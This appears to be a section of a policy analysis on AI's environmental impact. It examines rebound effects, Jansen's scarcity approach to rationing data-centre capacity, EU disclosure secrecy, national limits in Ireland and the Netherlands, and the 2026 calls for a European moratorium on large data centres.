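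Only the extra tasks that people run *because* of the lower cost count as rebound. If half of the new tasks would have been run anyway, because the population grew or the product improved, then efficiency did not cause that half, and those tasks would have used even more energy on the old equipment. This makes the Jevons paradox hard to prove, since a rising electricity bill is not enough evidence on its own.

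The size of the rebound also depends on how much cheaper the task becomes. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of an AI task, cutting its energy use by 40 percent lowers the cost by only 4 percent. Hardly anyone would respond by running 67 percent more tasks, the increase needed to cancel the energy savings. A faster chip or a smaller model can cut most of the cost because it saves hardware time as well as electricity. Jansen's worry therefore applies more to better chips and models than to better cooling.

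### Do efficiency gains really raise total use?

Jansen's PITG post makes the very strong general claim that efficiency gains in modern history "have not reduced but increased" overall consumption of natural resources, because people reinvest the money, time and energy they save.

Studies mostly find that rebound cancels only part of the savings from efficiency. Steve Sorrell's 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre found that direct rebound generally cancelled less than 30 percent of the savings for home heating and car travel in rich countries. Direct rebound excludes the energy used when people spend the money they save on other things, such as a flight. A 2021 review by Paul Brockway and colleagues, which included effects across the whole economy, concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. That is a serious problem for climate plans that count on efficiency,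 but Jansen's claim requires a rebound of 100 percent.

Data centres in the 2010s also fit the claim poorly. In a 2020 article in *Science*, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the world's data centres did 550 percent more computing in 2018 than in 2010 while using only about 6 percent more electricity. Energy per unit of computing fell by roughly 84 percent, much of it because operators ran several jobs on one server and moved work from small, inefficient server rooms to very large facilities. Total electricity use did rise slightly, as Jansen would predict, but efficiency gains offset nearly all of the growth in computing.

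This history makes some researchers wary of alarming forecasts. Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford note in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* that predictions of soaring electricity use made during the dot-com boom did not come true. They cite Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who blame poor data and a failure to account for improvements in equipment. But Luccioni and colleagues warn that AI may not follow the same path.

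More efficient and greener computing has not been enough so far. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres' electricity use rose from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023, and the global total has kept climbing since. Some of the efficiency gains of the 2010s were also hard to repeat, because a company can only save electricity once by moving its work out of a half-empty server room.

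In 2022 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, predicted that the carbon footprint of training AI models would "plateau, then shrink". Luccioni and colleagues compare this prediction with Google's 2024 environmental report, in which the company's emissions were 48 percent higher than in 2019, mainly because of data centres. The comparison is imperfect because training is only part of what Google's data centres do, but it shows that efficient machines did not stop the company's total emissions from rising.

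AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, despite the tenfold yearly fall in energy per task that the IEA reports. If both figures applied to the same kinds of task, those centres would have done at least 15 times as many. Some of that growth is surely rebound, where greater efficiency leads to more use. Better models and huge investment also contributed, and nobody has separated the three effects.

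One good reason to expect a larger rebound from AI than from heating is that people stop turning up the heating once they are warm, while a company with cheap AI agents can run thousands of them without anyone reading most of their output. Jansen's claim is too sweeping as a statement about modern history, but it may turn out to be right about AI.

### What the engineers can fairly reply

Engineers can answer that Jansen is asking the wrong people. Arkko and colleagues say that the IETF will not develop energy sources or "work on social issues", and that its role is measurement, protocol design and standards. A standards body has no authority to limit how much video a country's people watch. Jansen accepts in the slides that the engineers want to act but have a limited mandate, so the study is a better argument for involving governments than for blaming engineers.

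Toerless Eckert, who served on the workshop's programme committee, wrote in a comment under Manojlovic's article that "privileged" Western technologists cannot tell people with little or no internet access to stop adding more of it, and that connecting them will mean a lot of growth. He argued that internet services are among the easiest activities to power cleanly because they run almost entirely on electricity. He wanted activists to make the industry pay the full cost of its non-renewable energy.

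Cleaner power can lower total emissions even when energy use grows. In the example above, energy use rose by 20 percent when the number of tasks doubled. If the emissions from each unit of energy also fell by half, total emissions would drop by 40 percent. Jansen concedes in the PITG post that engineering measures will help reduce the internet's carbon emissions. The stronger part of the objection concerns the minerals, land and water that a larger network needs even when its electricity is clean.

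Engineers have started to discuss these too. The IETF's 2025 article discusses how to install less hardware and slow down upgrades, for instance with a "speed test" that would tell users whether a faster connection would make any difference to them. *Beyond Carbon*, a draft by Knodel, Adams and Thorne presented to an internet research group in July 2026, covers land, water, minerals and waste, and treats demand as something to change alongside supply. Thorne is Jansen's co-author, so this is partly the same critique, raised within the group itself. The measurement work that engineers put first is unfinished. According to the Internet Society's *Climate and Environmental Sustainability Within the IETF and IRTF*, there was still no common way in 2026 to get comparable energy-use data from different devices.

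### Can an economy grow while its damage falls?

This question is part of a larger dispute between green growth and degrowth, a planned reduction of economic activity to bring it within environmental limits. In *The infrastructural conditions of (de-)growth*, Pansera, Lloveras and Durrant (2024) argue that the internet's protocols, finance and network design are built on assumptions of perpetual growth. They also point out that degrowth supporters want well-being, which depends on infrastructure, so shrinking that infrastructure carelessly would undermine their goal.

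Supporters of green growth can point to countries that have cut emissions while getting richer. Britain roughly halved the greenhouse gases emitted on its territory between 1990 and 2022, while its economy grew by almost 80 percent. Part of that fall came from importing goods made elsewhere, but a 2023 study in *The Lancet Planetary Health* by Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel counted the carbon dioxide from making imports and still found 11 rich countries whose emissions fell between 2013 and 2019 as their economies grew. Jansen's phrase "little evidence" is too dismissive of these cases, at least for carbon.

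Vogel and Hickel still consider these declines far too slow. At those rates, the 11 countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 percent. Emissions could fall faster, and a rate from six years is a weak basis for a two-century forecast. But *Principles for a post-growth scenario of ambitious mitigation and high human well-being* (2026) notes that climate scenarios with continued growth typically rely on economies separating output from energy use faster than they ever have.

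The record on materials is worse. In a 2015 study with data up to 2008, Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues found that several rich economies seemed to be growing without using more raw materials, but most or all of this improvement disappeared when the researchers counted materials extracted abroad for imported goods. This finding matters for computing because a country can host a very clean data centre while most of the centre's embodied impact falls elsewhere.

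None of this determines how much computing a country should have. Britain's emissions fell mainly because it stopped burning coal, and they could keep falling while its data centres grow. A government could also restrict data centres in a crowded city without wanting the whole economy to shrink. Jansen's case for limits on computing does not depend on degrowth, and *The problem is growth* makes it unnecessarily hard to accept by tying the two together.

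The EU's emissions trading system already partly addresses the rebound effect by capping total carbon dioxide emissions from the bloc's power stations and heavy industry. If the cap holds, extra electricity for data centres raises the price of permits and forces cuts elsewhere, so total emissions under the cap need not rise. The cap doesn't limit water or mineral use, and the system lets whoever can pay the most decide what the electricity is used for.

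## What does Jansen propose instead of more computing?

Jansen wants governments to assume that there will never be enough energy, water, land and materials for all the computing companies want to do, and to decide which uses come first. Jansen and Cath (2024) called this a "scarcity approach" in *Down with Data Centres*, their report on a workshop in Brussels. They argued that existing rules treat natural resources as abundant, although data centres will increasingly have to compete for them.

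Jansen's example at the workshop was the metaverse, the virtual world that Meta was then promoting. Councils, governments and utility companies would have to ask whether land, water and renewable electricity should go to the metaverse or to households and public-interest computing. A permit would then depend on a data centre's purpose as well as its efficiency.

Jansen usually writes of "scarcity" and "limits" where other environmental writers say "sufficiency", or using less overall. The ideas overlap, and Jansen's question in the PITG post, how much internet people need and at what cost, is about sufficiency. But scarcity assumes only that supply is limited, and a government could ration electricity strictly while still using all of its supply. Jansen wants less use as well as fairer shares. Jansen's 2025 essay on equitable infrastructure describes a policy of "limits, reduction, and redistribution",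 of which "reduction" is closest to sufficiency.

### What experts wanted when they had to assume scarcity

Jansen and Niels ten Oever turned the idea into a study, which they published as the chapter *More Compute for a Burning Planet?* (2026). They conducted more than 20 interviews and three workshops, according to Jansen's slides. They asked experts to design data-centre policy for a world of limited resources. They call the method defamiliarisation, a term from literary theory for making an everyday thing look strange so that people notice what they take for granted, in this case growth.

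The experts shifted their focus from efficiency to the role of the state. Jansen and ten Oever report in *Infrastructural Ruptures*, a set of conference abstracts (Jansen, ten Oever and colleagues, 2025), that participants saw the state as responsible for limiting environmental damage and providing computing in the public interest. Participants also wanted to sort AI uses into categories and limit the unnecessary ones. According to Jansen's essay, they also asked for red lines against undesirable kinds of computing and data storage, and for an end-of-life plan for every large project.

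The method partly produced this result, since people told to plan for scarcity will naturally propose limits. The experts' decision to turn to the state is more informative, because they could instead have rationed through higher prices or tradable permits. A comparison group planning for abundance would have shown how much the instruction to plan for scarcity changed the answers.

Jansen also has reservations about the result, and writes in the slides that the imagined state "echoes a certain nostalgia" for the Western European welfare state, which people trusted to be competent and to protect their rights. The experts' proposals dealt more with redistribution and access than with dismantling colonial and extractive structures, so Europe could share its computing fairly without changing conditions at the mines.

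Participants at the 2024 workshop pointed out that governments subsidise data centres and come to rely on cloud companies, which makes them less willing to regulate. This is a problem for rationing, because the state that is supposed to do it has often invited the data centres in.

### Sharing out 100 megawatts

Suppose a town's grid has 100 megawatts (MW) to spare. A data centre applies for 70 MW, then a housing project for 40, then a bus company for 20 to charge electric buses. The three applications total 130 MW.

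| Applicant | Request (MW) | By order of application | By public priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Housing | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Transport | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If the grid company serves applicants in the order they applied, some of the homes have to wait and the buses keep running on diesel. If the town puts housing and transport first, the whole shortage falls on the data centre, which gets 40 MW. The town allocates all 100 MW either way, so the priority rule changes who gets the electricity without reducing the total.

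Suppose the data centre will need only 30 MW for its first few years and has reserved the rest for later, a practice Jansen and Thorne call air-booking. All three projects then fit, with 10 MW left over. A rule that makes applicants release capacity they are not using would solve the problem for those years without anyone having to decide whether homes or servers take priority.

*The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues, 2026), which Jansen co-wrote, reports that housing and 50 schools and daycares in the Netherlands could not go ahead because a large data centre had priority access to the grid. Since 2024, the Dutch energy regulator has let grid companies move some projects up the queue, including those that relieve congestion, provide security services, or meet basic needs such as housing and schools. Part of the scarcity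 approach is therefore already Dutch practice, though it applies only to newly available capacity, not to capacity that data centres have already reserved.

Officials can tell a school from a data centre, but choosing between kinds of computing would be much harder because the same servers may handle hospital records in the morning and generate advertising videos at night. Officials would have to rely on what operators told them, or reserve capacity for particular customers such as hospitals and universities. Jansen's categories of AI use would need much more detail before a permit office could apply them.

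### The demands in "Within Bounds"

The fullest list of demands is in *Within Bounds* (2025), a statement for the AI Action Summit in Paris that more than 90 organisations signed. The Green Screen Coalition, which Jansen co-leads, wrote it with four other organisations, including the critical infrastructure lab, so it reflects Jansen's thinking but not Jansen's alone.

Climate Change AI, the non-profit that David Rolnick co-founded, also signed, which suggests that people who want to use AI against climate change can also want limits on it. The coalition's wording is easier for them to support than "AI is not a climate solution" would be, because it rules AI out as a solution only if AI runs on fossil fuels and helps to extract oil and gas.

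The demands come in five groups, beginning with a phase-out of fossil fuels. Data centres could not use them, even in backup generators, and technology companies would have to end contracts that help oil companies explore and drill. Companies would also have to pay for *new* renewable power, because a data centre that buys the output of an existing wind farm may leave the farm's previous customers relying on gas power. The coalition supports its case with an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres could use over 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2026. The agency now expects them to use slightly less than that even in 2030.

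The second group, "computing within limits", is closest to the scarcity approach. Governments should place moratoria or caps on data centres' energy demand where necessary, and schools, hospitals and households should have priority. New sites must not use up water and land that people need. Computing that can wait should run when renewable power is plentiful. Governments should also ban hardware designed to wear out early.

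Two of these demands work against each other. An operator whose electricity is capped can do more computing only by replacing old servers with more efficient ones, so a cap encourages the quick hardware turnover that the coalition wants to slow down. Governments would need to limit new hardware too, or accept more waste in return for using less electricity.

The other three groups cover supply chains, participation and transparency. Technology companies would have to run their supply chains on renewable energy by 2030 and make sure mining does no harm. Affected communities would take part in decisions well before a project starts, and governments would stop criminalising climate protest. Operators would publish each site's expected impact before building it, and later its water use, electricity use and hardware waste.

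In their chapter, published four months earlier, Jansen and Thorne take a milder position and do not call for a cap. They recommend using hardware for longer, protecting whistleblowers, researching AI's effect on Europe's fresh water, and continuing to invest in renewable energy and carbon-aware computing. They also want governments to enforce the EU's directive on corporate sustainability reporting, which the EU has since narrowed to much larger companies. Their more ambitious ideas are community-owned computing and "universal basic digital services", but they do not estimate the cost of these or explain who would run them.

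### Mines, waste and jars of mud

Jansen goes beyond sharing out Europe's electricity for reasons of environmental justice. The chapter's claims about electronic waste rest on serious health studies. Researchers found raised levels of lead, nickel, cadmium and chromium in teenage scavengers at a dump in Lagos, and linked mothers' exposure to metals with birth outcomes in Guiyu. In the West Bank, they found a strong spatial association between childhood lymphoma and sites where people burn electronic waste. But these studies cover electronic waste in general, so they cannot show how much of the harm comes from AI servers.

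Jansen borrows the principle of keeping materials in the ground and applies it to mining. That would mean using less hardware in total, keeping servers, cables and routers in use longer, and redesigning equipment so that companies can reuse or recycle all of it. Jansen expects this to happen only if governments impose ecological rules and subsidise the research.

The local priority rule does not address this, because people who live beside a mine are not applying for a European town's grid capacity. *Within Bounds* asks for communities along the whole supply chain to have a say. But a server contains minerals from many places, and the coalition does not explain how those communities would take part in a decision about one building.

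Jansen's most unusual proposal is to replace silicon chips and fossil fuels with organic materials. In the University of Amsterdam's *From geopolitics to geobacter* (2026), ten Oever shows three jars of mud containing a bacterium that releases electrons as it breaks down organic matter. He says that making their own electricity led the lab's researchers to ask how to manage with what the bacterium supplied, rather than how much energy a product needed. Jansen's essay also mentions an art project that stores information in DNA.

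A jar of mud produces far less than a watt, which is too little to run a chatbot. In slides, Jansen describes the work as "not about functional prototypes", and it makes more sense as an exercise in designing for a fixed energy supply. Jansen wants states to fund research into computing without silicon, but offers no estimate of what such machines could do or whether making them would pollute less. The Dutch research institute TNO also starts from the scarcity of space and energy, but in *Future computing power for AI requires vision and collaboration* (2026) it hopes to address this with more efficient computing.

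### What operators already have to disclose

Rationing requires knowing who uses how much. Under a 2023 revision of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, data-centre operators must report their energy and water use, but the Commission's detailed rules keep the figures for individual sites confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed identical text, which the Commission adopted almost word for word.

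Ten legal scholars told the two journalists that the clause could break EU transparency rules, including the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The first draft did say that the data should appear "in aggregated form", but the industry's version went further and blocked freedom-of-information requests. Sources close to the Commission said it feared that operators would stop reporting if the figures became public. This is an odd argument, because reporting is a legal duty and most eligible sites had not reported anyway. The Commission considered only 80 percent of the data it did receive reliable.

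In *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (Jahangir, 2026), Schmidt describes a letter from 35 members of the European Parliament asking the Commission to end the secrecy. The Commission was planning labels with a few scores for each site, while most other information would stay confidential. Thorne and colleagues were still complaining about the secrecy in July.

The Netherlands is an exception because its authorities publish operators' reports online. Christiaan van Veen of Leitmotiv, a Dutch research and policy consultancy, told Jahangir that about 160 sites should have sent a report, but the authorities received 104. The electricity in those reports added up to about a fifth of what the national statistics office had calculated. The reporting sites were using about a third of their electrical capacity, so van Veen concluded that they were two-thirds empty.

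In IO+'s *We are already losing ground* (2026), however, Michiel Eielts, head of the Dutch division of the data-centre company Equinix, says that data centres are full and that Dutch companies are moving their computing abroad. Both accounts could be right, because a customer can rent a whole hall but use only a third of its power. Operators also keep some capacity free for peaks and breakdowns. Because so much electricity is missing from the reports, the one-third figure is a good reason to demand better data, but it doesn't prove that Europe has enough data centres.

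Leitmotiv also has a position in this dispute, since it supports a moratorium and signed the Amsterdam letter with Jansen's lab. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* also disputes that there is a shortage, but it relies on the same Leitmotiv research, so it is not independent evidence.

### What happened when Ireland and the Netherlands set limits

Ireland's energy regulator tightened the rules for connecting data centres in 2021, and the grid operator effectively stopped offering new connections around Dublin. Data centres' share of the country's electricity still rose, from 14 percent that year to 23 percent in 2025. Companies with existing contracts kept filling the capacity they had reserved, and some developers turned to the gas network to generate their own power.

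The regulator replaced this near-moratorium in December 2025. New data centres must now provide their own generation or batteries, and must eventually match 80 percent of their yearly electricity use with new Irish renewable power. The renewable power requirement resembles a demand in *Within Bounds*, but the requirement to provide generation or batteries may encourage operators to build gas generators.

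Residents of Zeewolde, in the Netherlands, opposed a huge data centre that Meta planned there, and the dispute affected the local elections. According to van Veen, Meta gave up and took the project to Spain. The Dutch government then banned hyperscale (very large) data centres in all but two locations.

The move to Spain is good evidence for the objection that limits only push projects elsewhere. Participants at Jansen and Cath's workshop had already raised this objection, saying that opposition in privileged places sends data centres to communities with less say. The move is also an argument for a Europe-wide rule, but a project could leave Europe too. If it went to the United States, its emissions might rise, because American electricity produces more carbon dioxide per unit, on average, than European electricity.

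Limits on construction also favour companies that applied first. Equinix had submitted plans for another site before Amsterdam imposed its 2025 moratorium on new data centres and extensions, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. If nobody else can build, existing capacity becomes more valuable. Non-European companies already dominate the cloud market, so a badly designed cap could protect the companies whose power Jansen wants to reduce.

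### The call for a moratorium

In July 2026, Jansen and three co-authors asked for a pause on new large data centres across Europe. They want the Commission to first show how much capacity Europe needs, who will benefit, and how construction fits with climate law and household energy bills. The article does not define "large". It also sets no end date, so the "temporary" pause could last until its supporters were satisfied with the Commission's answers.

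Protesters made the same demand on 6 and 7 November. Corder and Naishadham (2026), in *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam*, reported that organisers expected actions in 15 European countries. Dutch police detained 150 to 200 people at the Amsterdam site. Microsoft said it respected peaceful protest but did not condone unlawful or dangerous actions. A month earlier, more than 1,000 people in Milan had called for a moratorium on new projects. Localities across the United States had also just voted to adopt moratoria and other limits, according to DCD's *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe* (2026).

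A coalition of more than 100 groups organised the European campaign, and Jansen's article is not evidence that Jansen started or led it. The campaign's reasons are also much broader. Stop Dirty Data Centres (2026) lists job losses, surveillance, warfare and young people's mental health alongside energy and water, so someone could join the protests without a view on AI as a climate solution.

Supporters of expansion reply that Europe needs its own computing. The EU has about 9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, less than a quarter of the American total, according to Turki's *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (2026). Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society told Turki that building is "fundamentally necessary to maintain sovereignty", but that Europe should first ask what it wants to use AI for. Thorne and colleagues answer that American technology companies and the firms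 that rent space to them will dominate new construction. If they are right, tripling capacity could leave Europe as dependent on American companies as before, even with more data centres on its soil. But a blanket pause would also stop European-owned centres.

It could also stop useful projects. Most of the climate applications in Joshi's audit need fairly little computing and could probably run in existing centres, but a large new centre for medical research would have to wait along with one for video generation. A priority rule could allow the research centre to go ahead if officials could verify its purpose.
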